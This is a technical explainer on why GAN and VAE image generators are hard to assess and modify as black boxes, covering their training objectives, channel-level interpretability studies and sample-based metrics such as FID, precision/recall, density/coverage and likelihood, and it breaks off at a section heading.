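# Why GANs and VAEs are hard to assess and modify as black boxes

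## What GANs and VAEs compute, and in what sense they are black boxes

A generative model is a program that produces new examples resembling those in a training set, such as new faces from a collection of faces. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are two families of generative models. Both consist of neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. A programmer chooses the shape of the chain, and training sets its constants, called weights. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) described the VAE, and *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) described the GAN a few months later.

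GANs and VAEs both contain a generator (usually called the decoder in a VAE), a network that turns random numbers, called latent variables, into data. After training, both produce an image by drawing latent variables and running them through the generator. They differ in how training sets the weights.

### From random numbers to an image

One early generator is small enough to follow from input to output. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on just over three million pictures of bedrooms. Its generator, known as DCGAN, starts from 100 latent variables drawn from a uniform distribution. The first layer multiplies them by a matrix and rearranges the result into a stack of small grids. Four more layers enlarge the grids, and the last outputs a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. If each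 of these four layers doubles the width and height, as is usual, the first grids measure 4 × 4.

Each grid in such a stack is a channel. The number that a channel takes at one position, for one sample, is an activation. The enlarging layers compute activations by convolution. For channel $c$ at position $p$, the layer takes a small patch around $p$ in every channel of the previous layer, multiplies each activation in the patch by a weight, adds everything up and applies a non-linear function:

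$$a_c(p) = \phi\Big(b_c + \sum_{c'}\sum_{\delta} w_{c,c',\delta}\; a'_{c'}(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $a'$ is the activations of the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over the patch, $b_c$ is a constant for the channel, and $\phi$ in DCGAN replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are the same at every position, so a channel responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs in the grid. The layer enlarges the grid by spacing the incoming activations apart and filling the gaps with the same kind of weighted sum. DCGAN also rescales the inputs of most layers to mean zero and variance one, which stabilises training. Its output layer maps every pixel value into the range from −1 to 1.

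The size of the grid matters for any analysis because it determines how much of the image a change at one position affects. In a 4 × 4 grid, one position corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in the finished image, plus some spill-over into neighbouring blocks. A change there can move a bed, while a change in the last layers affects a few pixels.

### The two training objectives

A GAN needs a second network during training, the discriminator $D$. It takes an image and outputs the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator $G$. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the training problem as a game between the two:

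$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images $x$, and is highest when the discriminator gives every real image a probability of 1. The second is an average over draws of the latent variables $z$, and is highest when the discriminator gives every generated image a probability of 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it, though the generator affects only the second term. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and the generator usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, because the original term gives it almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator gives generated images probabilities near 0.

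Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out where the game ends if both networks have unlimited capacity. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Putting that back into the objective leaves the generator with

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. So the generator reaches the optimum exactly when its images have the same distribution as the data.

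This formula depends on the generator only through $p_g$, not through its layers or channels. Suppose one bedroom generator controls windows with a single channel, and another uses 200 channels that also affect lamps and doors. If both produce the same distribution of bedrooms, they get the same score. Training may still produce a tidy arrangement like the first, because the architecture and optimisation method make some solutions easier to reach than others. But the formula doesn't reward that arrangement, so somebody has to check whether it is there.

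A VAE has an encoder in place of a discriminator. The encoder takes a training example $x$ and outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latent values that could have produced it, in the standard version a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent variable. Ideally training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the data under the model. That requires an integral over all possible latent values, which nobody can compute for a decoder of any complexity. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, now generally known as the evidence lower bound:

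$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]$$

The last term scores reconstruction: the model encodes $x$, draws latent values from the resulting distribution, and computes how probable the decoder makes the original $x$ given those values. The first term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian. It keeps the latent values that the decoder receives in training close to those it receives when generating images from samples of the prior. For Gaussians the penalty has a closed form, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. If that holds for every image, the latent variables carry no information about the image, so minimizing the penalty conflicts with accurate reconstruction.

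This objective constrains the model a little more than the GAN's does, because the latent variables must be recoverable from the data and roughly Gaussian. It still doesn't specify which latent variable should control hair colour and which the angle of the head, and unlabelled data alone generally cannot determine this either. The decoder's channels affect the objective only through the decoder's output distribution, $p(x|z)$.

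### Readable weights, unknown roles

GANs and VAEs are black boxes in the sense that people don't know what roles their weights and activations play. Anyone with the file can print every weight and, for any sample, every activation, unlike with the sealed device that "black box" often suggests, such as a commercial model that outsiders can query but not open. But without knowing what these numbers do, people end up judging or changing the model only through its inputs and outputs. Radford and colleagues described a constant criticism of neural networks, that there is little understanding of what they do "in the form of a simple human-consumable algorithm".

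These networks are hard to understand partly because they are large. A recent image decoder from the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0* series, discussed below, has about 248 million parameters. But a much smaller network would also be hard to understand. A single weight $w_{c,c',\delta}$ gives the strength with which channel $c'$ feeds channel $c$ at a certain offset. To know how that weight affects the image, one has to know what $c'$ responds to, which depends on all the weights before it, and what later layers do with $c$, which depends on all the weights after it. The non-linear function also sets the activation to zero where the weighted sum is negative, so the same weight can strongly affect one sample and have no effect on another.

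*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) notes that the generator can be split at any layer into two functions, one from the latent variables to that layer's activations $r$ and one from $r$ to the image. The image depends only on $r$, so if it contains a tree, $r$ must contain the information that there is a tree. The open question is whether that information is in a few channels that a person could find and switch off, or spread across all the channels together with information about the rest of the image.

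Whether this ignorance matters depends on what one wants to do with the model, and assessing it is a different task from modifying it. Assessing a generator means finding out what it has learned, where it fails and why. Bau and colleagues ask, for example, what a network has to know to produce a picture of a church, what causes the occasional very unrealistic image, and why one GAN variant works better than another. Looking at samples will reveal the unrealistic images but not what causes them.

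Modifying a generator means changing one behaviour and keeping the rest. In 2015, Radford and colleagues tried to stop a generator from drawing windows in bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes by hand around the windows in 150 generated images. Then they used the activations in the second-highest convolutional layer to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that predicted whether a position lay on a window. They removed all 200 channels that had positive weights in the regression, at every position, and generated new samples. The network mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place.

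This result is encouraging for so crude a method, but it is harder to verify that the rest of the image was preserved than that the windows were removed. The regression selected channels that correlate with windows, and some of the 200 may well affect other features too. The evidence is a comparison of images with and without the removal, which doesn't measure how much else changed.

Most early work on the insides of neural networks dealt with classifiers, whereas changes inside a generator can be easy to see but harder to measure. A classifier takes an image and returns relatively few scores, perhaps a thousand for the ImageNet categories. If someone switches off a channel, they can run the classifier on labelled images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Switching off a channel in a generator with 64 × 64 colour output can change up to 12,288 numbers at once, and there is no correct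 output to compare them with, because no one has specified which bedroom a given set of random numbers should produce. A person can see that the window has gone, but measuring this over thousands of samples requires another tool, which makes its own mistakes. Bau and colleagues used a separate network that labels the objects in an image.

Although a generator's outputs are harder to grade than a classifier's, the effects of changing its internals are easier to observe because they appear directly in the generated image. With a classifier, the researcher must work backwards to find which input features a channel corresponds to.

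### Where the claim comes from

The pairing of "assess" and "modify" comes from the abstract of *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), where Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf write that the complexity of the inner elements of GANs and VAEs "makes their functioning challenging to assess and modify", and that in this respect the architectures behave as black box models. Their workshop abstract from earlier that year, *Intrinsic disentanglement*, has nearly the same sentence, with "interpret" instead of "assess". The longer paper appeared in 2020 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

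Their introduction argues that people understand well how they train a network and what it learns to generate, but that it is unclear whether the trained network builds its output step by step from features a person could name. For example, a face generator may or may not encode the eyes internally, independently of the other facial features. They attribute the difficulty of finding out to the network's non-linearities and very large number of parameters.

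Besserve and colleagues make this claim to motivate a research programme, and they did not try to measure how hard assessment or modification is. They also did not regard the difficulty as final, since the same abstract reports that groups of channels in face generators are to some degree separable. The claim is best read as describing a trained model before anyone has analysed it.

### Present use

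In 2018, Besserve and colleagues described GANs and VAEs as the state of the art in learning to generate images. Neither is the state of the art on its own any more. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, calls latent diffusion the dominant paradigm in image synthesis. A diffusion model is a network that turns noise into data by removing the noise in many small steps. A latent diffusion model does this in a compressed space to save computation, and typically uses a VAE to do the compressing.

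The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current system of this kind. A VAE encoder turns images into latent variables, a diffusion network learns to produce new latent variables that match a written prompt, and the VAE decoder turns those into pixels. The system uses far more latent variables than DCGAN's 100. One of the VAEs in the Qwen series reduces width and height by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 channels, so an image of 2048 × 2048 pixels becomes a 128 × 128 grid with 64 numbers at each position, about a million in all.

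These VAEs also differ somewhat from the 2013 recipe. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that most latent diffusion work gives the KL penalty a very small weight, for instance one millionth, to favour faithful reconstruction. At that weight, according to *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026), the penalty is "not a generative prior" and only keeps the latent variables within bounds. One therefore can't expect to get a sensible picture by decoding Gaussian random numbers. The diffusion network has to supply the latent variables, so a flaw in the final image could come from either network.

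The VAE is often trained partly as a GAN. *AlignTok* (2025) gives the customary training loss for these autoencoders as the sum of pixel error, perceptual error (the difference between image features that another network computes) and an adversarial term from a discriminator, often with a KL penalty. The Qwen team dropped both the KL penalty and the adversarial term from its new VAEs. It found that the KL penalty interfered with aligning the latent variables with features from a pretrained vision network, and that the adversarial term was unnecessary given enough data and training. The resulting models are called VAEs mainly because they were developed from earlier ones. Other developers omit the autoencoder and train diffusion models directly on pixels, an approach studied in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

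Some work also aims for more organised latent variables. *Lens* (2026) describes a shift from autoencoders designed only for accurate reconstruction, whose latent variables may be semantically entangled, to autoencoders designed to produce latent variables that a diffusion model can learn from easily. The purpose is faster training and better images, which does not guarantee that a person can interpret the latent variables.

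GANs are still used and studied without diffusion models. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) surveys their use in image synthesis, in sharpening and repairing images, and in translating one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a face. It focuses on small training sets, a pressing problem in manufacturing and healthcare because the anomalies of interest are rare. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) defends GANs and proposes a modern baseline.

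The adversarial objective is now also used to speed up diffusion models. Engineers train a "student" to do in one step or a few what a slow model does in many, with a discriminator comparing the student's output with real data or with the slow model's samples. *NitroFusion2* (2026) uses nearly the same loss as the 2014 GAN, but it adds noise to both kinds of sample before they reach the discriminator, and most of the discriminator is a frozen diffusion model. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists such systems for images, video and the sharpening of low-resolution pictures. *ROAD* (2026) scales up adversarial training for one-step distillation, and *Stable Audio 3* (2026) combines an adversarial loss with two others to train a one-step audio generator.

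A one-step student takes random numbers and a prompt and computes a sample in a single pass. The bedroom generator of 2015 worked the same way, but without a prompt and with a much smaller network.

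## Scoring a model by its samples

The most common way to assess a generator without examining its internals is to draw a large set of samples, often tens of thousands, and compare the set with real data. The same procedure works for a GAN, a VAE or a diffusion model.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in three steps. First, a pretrained network converts every real and every generated image into a list of numbers, called its features or embedding. The evaluator then estimates how the features of each set are distributed and computes how far apart the two distributions are.

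The conversion to features is needed because distances between raw pixels match human judgement poorly. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, took a 28 × 28 crop of each of 50,000 small photographs, shifted the crop by a few pixels, and looked for the nearest original crop by pixel distance. In their examples, a two-pixel shift, which is barely visible, was enough to make a different photograph the nearest one. Features from an image classifier match human judgement better, but the score misses any difference that the classifier discards.

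### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard score for image generators. They took their features from the last pooling layer of Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. From the features of all the training images they computed a mean vector $m_w$ and a covariance matrix $C_w$, and from 50,000 generated images a mean $m$ and a covariance $C$. The score is

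$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the average features. The second compares how much the features vary and which of them vary together, and it is zero when the covariances are equal. A lower score is better. The formula gives the squared Fréchet (or Wasserstein-2) distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances, so it doesn't measure any other differences between the feature distributions.

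To check FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities in six ways, such as blurring them, covering parts with black rectangles and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. The Inception Score, an older measure that uses no statistics of real images, sometimes stayed flat or improved as the damage increased.

A one-dimensional example shows the blind spot. Suppose the real data take the values −1 and +1 equally often, and a model draws from a standard normal distribution. In one dimension the formula reduces to $(m-m_w)^2+(s-s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are the standard deviations. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score is zero, the best possible. Yet about 68% of the model's draws lie between −1 and 1, where there are no real data, and practically none equals −1 or +1. Without the Gaussian approximation,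 the squared Fréchet distance between the actual distributions is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40.

Real features have far more dimensions, but the limitation is the same. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) reproduces an example by Tsitsulin and colleagues in which FID can't tell apart two different distributions with the same first three moments.

FID has practical problems too. A finite sample gives a biased estimate, usually too high when the sample is small. Borji reports that Chong and Forsyth found the bias depends on the generator as well as on the number of images, so even a comparison at equal sample sizes can be somewhat unfair. Parmar and colleagues found that software libraries resize images differently, which can change the score a lot. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports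 that the FID of the face generator StyleGAN also fluctuated during training, often by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive iterations.

The features may also be wrong for the data. Naeem and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet behave unexpectedly on images unlike natural photographs. They got more sensible evaluations from a network with random weights for handwritten digits and sound spectrograms.

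### Separate scores for realism and variety

A generator can fail by producing unrealistic images or too few kinds of image, and a single number combines the two failures. The literature calls realism "fidelity" and variety "diversity".

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four StyleGAN setups that differed in training time and in truncation, which restricts the generator's inputs to a central region to get better but less varied images. Two setups had almost the same FID, even though one made high-quality faces with limited variation and nearly all the faces from the other looked bad. A third setup had the best FID, but some of its faces were visibly distorted.

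Their remedy was to estimate the region that each set of features occupies. Around each real feature vector $X_i$, they draw a sphere $B(X_i)$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the real ones, and they do the same for each generated vector $Y_j$ among the generated ones. With $N$ real and $M$ generated samples,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\Big[Y_j\in\bigcup_i B(X_i)\Big],\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\Big[X_i\in\bigcup_j B(Y_j)\Big]$$

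where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision is thus the fraction of generated samples that fall in the real region, and recall the fraction of real samples that fall in the generated region. They set $k=3$ and used 50,000 samples of each kind.

These scores separated the StyleGAN setups as intended. They also exposed a failure in BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. For the classes "lemon" and "broccoli", its recall was very low, so it had missed much of the variation, but its FID was quite good. Lemons don't vary much, and if the real features are close together, leaving some out raises FID only slightly.

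The weak point of this method is the spheres. One unusual real image, far from all the others, gets an enormous sphere, and a generator that puts junk inside it gains precision. Naeem and colleagues therefore proposed a different pair:

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[Y_j\in B(X_i)\big],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, j:\ Y_j\in B(X_i)\big]$$

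Density counts how many spheres around real samples contain each generated sample, so a generated sample inside only one outlier's sphere adds little, while one in a crowded region adds a lot. In the original paper's illustration of the outlier problem, precision is 100% and density is 60%. Coverage is the fraction of real samples whose spheres contain at least one generated sample. It uses only spheres around real data, which generated outliers cannot enlarge.

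The earlier one-dimensional example shows how much this choice matters. With many real points at exactly −1 and +1, each point's nearest neighbours are at distance zero, so the spheres around the real points have zero radius and contain no draws from the normal distribution. Precision, density and coverage are therefore all 0. Recall is supposed to measure diversity, as coverage is, but it is close to 1 because the spheres around the generated draws overlap and include −1 and +1.

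One advantage of density and coverage over precision and recall is that their expected values for a perfect model have simple formulas. Density should average 1. When the real and generated samples are large and equal in size, a real point goes uncovered only if the $k$ points nearest to it are all real, which has probability $1/2^k$. Expected coverage is therefore $1-1/2^k$, or about 0.969 for the recommended $k=5$, whatever the data.

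Researchers kept looking for better definitions after both pairs were proposed. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that several of these scores, including coverage, can be derived as endpoints of a curve of trade-offs between precision and recall. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

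Reading a fidelity metric without its paired diversity metric is also risky. *PALATE* (Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 13 models of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On fidelity alone, a GAN called ACGAN-Mod would be better than StyleGAN-XL, with a density of 2.06 against 0.69 and a precision of 0.84 against 0.72. But its recall was 0.01 and its coverage 0.07, and its Fréchet distance was about six times that of StyleGAN-XL.

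### Likelihood as a test

An older and seemingly more principled test is to compute the probability that the model assigns to real images that were not in its training data. The logarithm of this probability is the log-likelihood. A GAN provides no formula for it, and a VAE provides only the lower bound from its training objective. But Theis and colleagues showed with a short argument that even an exact value would be a poor guide to sample quality.

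Take a good model $p$ and a model $q$ that outputs noise. Build a mixture that draws from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ otherwise. Since $0.99\,q(x)$ can't be negative,

$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big]\ \ge\ \log\big[0.01\,p(x)\big]=\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), on any image, and so on average. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the image, while the log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to it. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the loss is at most 0.0015 nats per number. Real models of such images can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture would therefore keep its place in almost any ranking, even though 99 of every 100 images it produced would be noise.

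If $q$ returns stored training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.6 nats. A model that consists only of stored images produces convincing samples but has a very poor likelihood on unseen images. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent, and that people should evaluate a model on its intended application.

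Researchers without access to a model's likelihood sometimes estimated it from samples, by placing a small Gaussian around each sample and scoring test images under the resulting density. On handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution got 243 nats by this method, and samples from a simple clustering model got 313. Because a higher score is supposed to indicate a better model, the method isn't much use for comparing models.

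Likelihood can fail even at recognising unfamiliar data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images. The models appeared to capture low-level statistics of the images more than their content. For a constant-volume version of Glow, an invertible network, the mathematics implied the same result whatever the weights.

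Part of the puzzle comes from high-dimensional geometry and appears even without a neural network. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where the log density is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical draw. But draws almost never land near the origin, because their average squared distance from it is 3,072. A point can therefore have a very high likelihood and still be nothing like a sample. A similar effect may raise the likelihood of smooth, low-contrast images.

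One attempted fix divides the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on perturbed images, in the hope that the low-level statistics cancel, but this method is fragile. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tests it on SVHN pictures at different brightness levels. The score is how often the test ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. With one kind of perturbation, the score was 0.995 at a fifth of normal brightness, 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. The choice of dataset may also matter. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) argues that a distribution mismatch makes SVHN a misleading benchmark. There is still no simple rule for telling when a high likelihood means that data is familiar.

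### Testing the scores themselves

Since 2019, researchers have responded to each newly discovered flaw in precision and recall by proposing a new pair of metrics, which they usually tested on that flaw. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran each of six pairs of metrics through 14 sanity checks, most of them from earlier papers, to see whether the new metrics also avoid the flaws that other researchers had found.

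The checks use artificial distributions, for which the right answer is known. In the simplest check, the real data come from a standard Gaussian in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions, and the "generated" data come from the same Gaussian with its mean shifted. Other checks add an outlier, widen the distribution, remove some of the ten clusters in a mixture, or place the data on two concentric spheres that don't touch. Some test whether the metric detects a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, or the difference between continuous numbers and their rounded values.

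A program decided whether each metric passed each test. For the shifted Gaussian, a metric should peak where the distributions coincide and fall on either side. It passed only if the peak was at least 0.2 higher than both ends, with some tolerance for irregularities in the curve. A separate, stricter criterion required values within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and within 0.05 of 1 in the middle. The curves were averages over ten repeats, mostly with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points. A metric had to pass in every dimension tested. Experts could reasonably disagree about what a diversity metric should do in some cases, for instance when the generated data cover the real data but spread far beyond them. In those cases, Räisä and colleagues accepted either answer if the metric gave it consistently.

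The 14 checks yield 30 such criteria for every metric. Fourteen of the criteria concern general behaviour, such as rising and falling in the right places, and 13 concern correct values in extreme cases. The other three concern sample sizes and changes of units. Adding up the failures in the published results gives this table, with the fidelity metric first in each cell:

| Pair | How it works | Failed, of all 30 | Failed, of the 14 on general behaviour |
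|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision / recall | Spheres around every point, as defined above | 19 / 21 | 6 / 9 |
| Density / coverage | Spheres around real points only | 12 / 17 | 6 / 9 |
| Integrated α-precision / β-recall | A learned embedding, with one large sphere around a chosen share of the data | 19 / 21 | 8 / 9 |
| Precision cover / recall cover | Disregards regions of very low probability | 20 / 17 | 10 / 10 |
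| Symmetric precision / recall | The lower of two versions, with spheres around real or generated points | 20 / 21 | 9 / 9 |
| Probabilistic precision / recall | Estimated probability of belonging to a region, in place of yes or no | 17 / 20 | 5 / 7 |

Density has the fewest failures overall, but probabilistic precision does slightly better on general behaviour alone, so the ranking of the metrics depends on what one wants from them. All twelve behaved sensibly when the mean of a Gaussian moved, but none passed the check with one differing dimension or the one with rounded numbers. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the cause is Euclidean distance, which all the metrics use in some form, because the small random differences in all the other dimensions mask a large difference in one.

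Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. In 64 dimensions, for example, integrated α-precision reached only about 0.5 for perfect data, a value that indicates bad data in fewer dimensions. Density was about 1 when the distributions were identical but rose to around 200 in some high-dimensional checks where they differed.

They also answer three objections. The first is that toy distributions are unrealistic. They reply that real data probably contain several of these difficulties at once, so a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. The second is that some individual checks may be irrelevant or faulty. They reply that an implausibly large number of checks would have to be discarded before any metric passed all the rest. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, and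 add only that users must know which failures apply to their case.

The third objection seems the strongest, and it limits what one should conclude from the failure counts. The criteria overlap, and many concern exact values, which matter less to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. But failures on general behaviour still matter for that comparison, because a metric may move in the wrong direction or fail to move when it should.

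*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) limits the size of the spheres and calibrates the scores to make them easier to interpret. *CADMA* (2026) addresses a different weakness of coverage, which is that one generated sample can cover many real ones. It pairs samples off, so each generated sample can count for at most one real sample whose sphere contains it.

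Suppose there are four real and four generated samples. One generated sample lies within the spheres around all four real samples, and the other three lie far away. Coverage is 4/4. Only one generated sample can be paired with a real one, so the new score is 1/4. The difference, 3/4, measures under-represented regions. A second measure counts generated samples that crowd into regions with too few real ones to pair with.

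In four tests on artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 images, the new score differed from the correct value by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.035 for clipped coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Clipped coverage did slightly better in one of the four tests. The new score's advantage over ordinary coverage is large, but its proposers ran these tests on data they had damaged in the ways their method was built to detect.

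### Copied training data

A generator that stores its training images and returns them can score very well on most of these metrics. FID originally compared samples with the training set, so a perfect copy of that set gets the ideal score of zero.

A model that generates only two images can get perfect precision and recall. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs one that stores the two training images farthest apart in feature space. Precision is 1 because both images are real. Recall is the fraction of real images that lie inside spheres drawn around the generated images. With $k=1$, each sphere reaches to the nearest other generated image, so its radius here is the largest distance between any two training images. The spheres therefore contain all the training images, and very probably the test images, which makes recall 1.

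The traditional way to check whether a model is copying its training data is to print samples beside their nearest training images. But a small shift can easily change an image's nearest neighbour in pixel space, so a model that returns slightly shifted copies will pass. Theis and colleagues thought this check was suitable only for the most obvious cases of copying.

Later tests mostly rely on a held-out set, real images that were not used in training. Meehan and colleagues, in work that Borji describes, compare the distance from generated samples to the training set with the distance from held-out images to the training set. If the generated samples are systematically closer, the model is probably copying. For a competition in generating pictures of dogs, Bai and colleagues instead computed the average distance $s$ from each generated image to its most similar training image. If $s$ was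 below a threshold, they divided the FID by $s$ (plus a tiny constant), so an average distance of 0.1 would make the FID about ten times worse.

Dziarmaga and colleagues propose a score called PALATE, which is computed only on sufficiently realistic generated samples. With their settings, it is the mismatch between generated samples and test images, divided by the sum of that mismatch and the mismatch between generated samples and training images. A score above 0.5 means that the samples match the training data better than the test data, and the score approaches 1 for a model that resamples its training images.

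Across 24 evaluations of GANs, diffusion models and others, PALATE's values ran from 0.4999 to 0.5018. It is hard to know what such small differences mean in practice. The ordering also conflicts with that of Authenticity, a test that classifies each sample as original or copied. Authenticity classified 87% of the samples from the GAN called WGAN-GP as original and 93% of those from StyleGAN2-ada, so by that test WGAN-GP copies more. PALATE gave WGAN-GP 0.5000 and StyleGAN2-ada 0.5010, which ranks StyleGAN2-ada as copying more. Someone worried about a model leaking private photographs would need to look at the suspicious images, because an average can hide a handful of exact copies.

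### From a ranking to a cause

A score can support a ranking of two models if both are scored with the same feature network, number of samples, image-resizing software and set of real images. The gap between their scores also has to exceed the variation between training runs and checkpoints. Even then, the models may rank differently on another test. Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier on images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy was 27.9% lower than that of a classifier trained on real images. Borji reports that FID did not predict how models would do on this test.

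Scores can help find causes if researchers also change the model in a controlled way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues retrained StyleGAN with one design choice altered at a time. Removing a layer meant to increase variation raised precision and lowered recall, while turning off the gradual growth of the network during training lowered both. These comparisons link a change in scores to a design choice, but each one required retraining the model, and they don't show how removing the layer affected the network's channels.

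A finished model's scores depend only on its samples, much as the GAN objective depends only on the output distribution. Models with similar scores can therefore work differently inside, as variants of StyleGAN3 with nearly equal FID do. An evaluator also cannot tell from these scores what content is missing, and needs something like counts of the objects in each image to find out. ACGAN-Mod's recall of 0.01 means that nearly all the real images lie outside the region its samples occupy, but the recall would be the same whether the generator had never learned to make such images or could make them only from latent values that random sampling almost never reaches.

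## Deciding whether to look inside the network

Studying the inside of a generator takes time and special tools, so it makes sense to check first whether output tests can answer the question. They often can when somebody is choosing between finished models for a fixed use. For example, if the model will supply extra pictures for training a classifier, one can run Ravuri and Vinyals' classifier test on each candidate and keep the one with the best accuracy. Why that model wins doesn't matter for this choice, as long as the test resembles the use. Borji makes a similar point about human judges, saying that doctors are better than crowd workers for finding out whether a GAN can produce X-rays that show pneumonia.

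Output tests help less when someone wants to explain a defect, predict how the model will handle new combinations, repair one behaviour without changing the others, or use the model as evidence about its training data.

### Questions that samples leave open

A defect in the samples usually has several possible causes. A smudge on generated faces might come from smudged training photographs, the training objective or one badly designed layer, and the smudge looks the same in each case.

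A model's samples mostly show combinations that were common in training, so they reveal little about whether it can produce new ones. Besserve and colleagues want to put an object in front of a background that it never appeared with, much as people can imagine an elephant in a china shop. If a training set has 20 kinds of animal, each in its own landscape, there are 400 possible pairs, and a good model's samples will show about 20 of them. Drawing more samples won't reveal whether different channels control the animal and the landscape, in which case one could combine the two freely, or whether the same channels control both. One can find out by changing the channels and looking at the result. Besserve and colleagues hope to use such combinations for style transfer that takes little computation and for testing recognition systems on objects in unusual surroundings.

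The reasons for repairing a network locally are mostly practical. StyleGAN2, a face generator discussed below, took nine days to train on a machine with eight GPUs. If an unwanted behaviour depends on a few channels, the owner can switch them off without any training. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) removed visual artefacts from a generator by switching off 20 of the 512 channels in one layer. A person could typically find these channels in ten minutes. Retraining might also remove the artefacts, but it changes all the weights, so the owner would have to repeat every test the old model passed.

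Researchers also hope to learn about the data from the model. Bau and colleagues found windows harder to remove from generated bedrooms than from generated conference rooms. They suggest this is because building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the generator had no windowless bedrooms to learn from. This is weak evidence about bedrooms, because Radford and colleagues had mostly removed the windows from another generator's bedrooms by switching off 200 channels. The difficulty may therefore depend on the network and on the number of channels switched off. Counting windows in the training photographs would be more direct, but someone who has only the model can't do that.

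The case for looking inside the network also depends on whether doing so has helped explain faults. Researchers found the causes of two well-documented faults in image-translation models without examining any channels.

### A photograph stored in a map

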